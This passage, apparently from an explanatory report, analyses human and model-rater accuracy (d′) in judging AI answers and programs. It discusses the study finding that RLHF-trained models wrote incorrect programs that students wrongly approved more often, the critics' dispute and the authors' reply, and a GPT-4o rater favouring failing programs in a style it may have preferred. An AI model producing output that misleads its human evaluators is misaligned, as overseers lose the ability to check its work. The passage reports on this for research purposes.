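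The estimate of 0.9 is close to the 0.86 from the factual pairs only by coincidence. The students tested code, while the annotators compared paragraphs about facts, and the errors in the programs were a model's own mistakes rather than planted. The students' d′ also fell by about two thirds when only the programs changed, so d′ depends heavily on the responses even when the people and the task stay the same.

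Results from model raters also suggest that a d′ from one subject area should not be assumed to hold in another. With the same detailed prompt, GPT-4o picked the better response in 78% of Findeis and colleagues' factual pairs (d′ = 1.09) but only 38% of their program pairs (d′ = −0.43), where it tended to prefer the failing program. Findeis and colleagues suggest that it may have favoured the style of GPT-4, which wrote the failing programs.

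The payment scheme makes it difficult to use Wen and colleagues' confidence ratings to check whether the students' evidence had equal variance. A student who claimed 100% confidence earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for an incorrect one. With 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2, and an answer of "unsure" earned $2. Claiming certainty paid more on average whenever the student had better than a one-in-six chance of being right. A student who tossed a coin would average $5 by claiming certainty and $3 by claiming 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues also caution against treating the ratings as true probabilities.

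The dispute over how the model was trained matters less for these measurements than for the paper's claim about ordinary RLHF, because the students approved more of the incorrect programs written after that training, whatever made those programs misleading. The critics failed to reproduce the simulated effect in a separate question-answering task once they gave the models the full text. For programming, they argue in a forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that the limit on program length may have encouraged denser code that is harder to check, though they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect. In a reply on the same page, the original team defends truncation as common practice and stands by its claim.

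Both datasets are now mainly of historical interest. The factual answers came from GPT-4o mini, and the programs from a seven-billion-parameter coding model. Newer models make different mistakes, which may be harder to find. The 2026 painting study by Zhao and colleagues is more recent, but d′ can't be calculated from it. For an up-to-date estimate of human d′, researchers would need to have people judge current models' responses both singly and in pairs, and to check which responses are correct.
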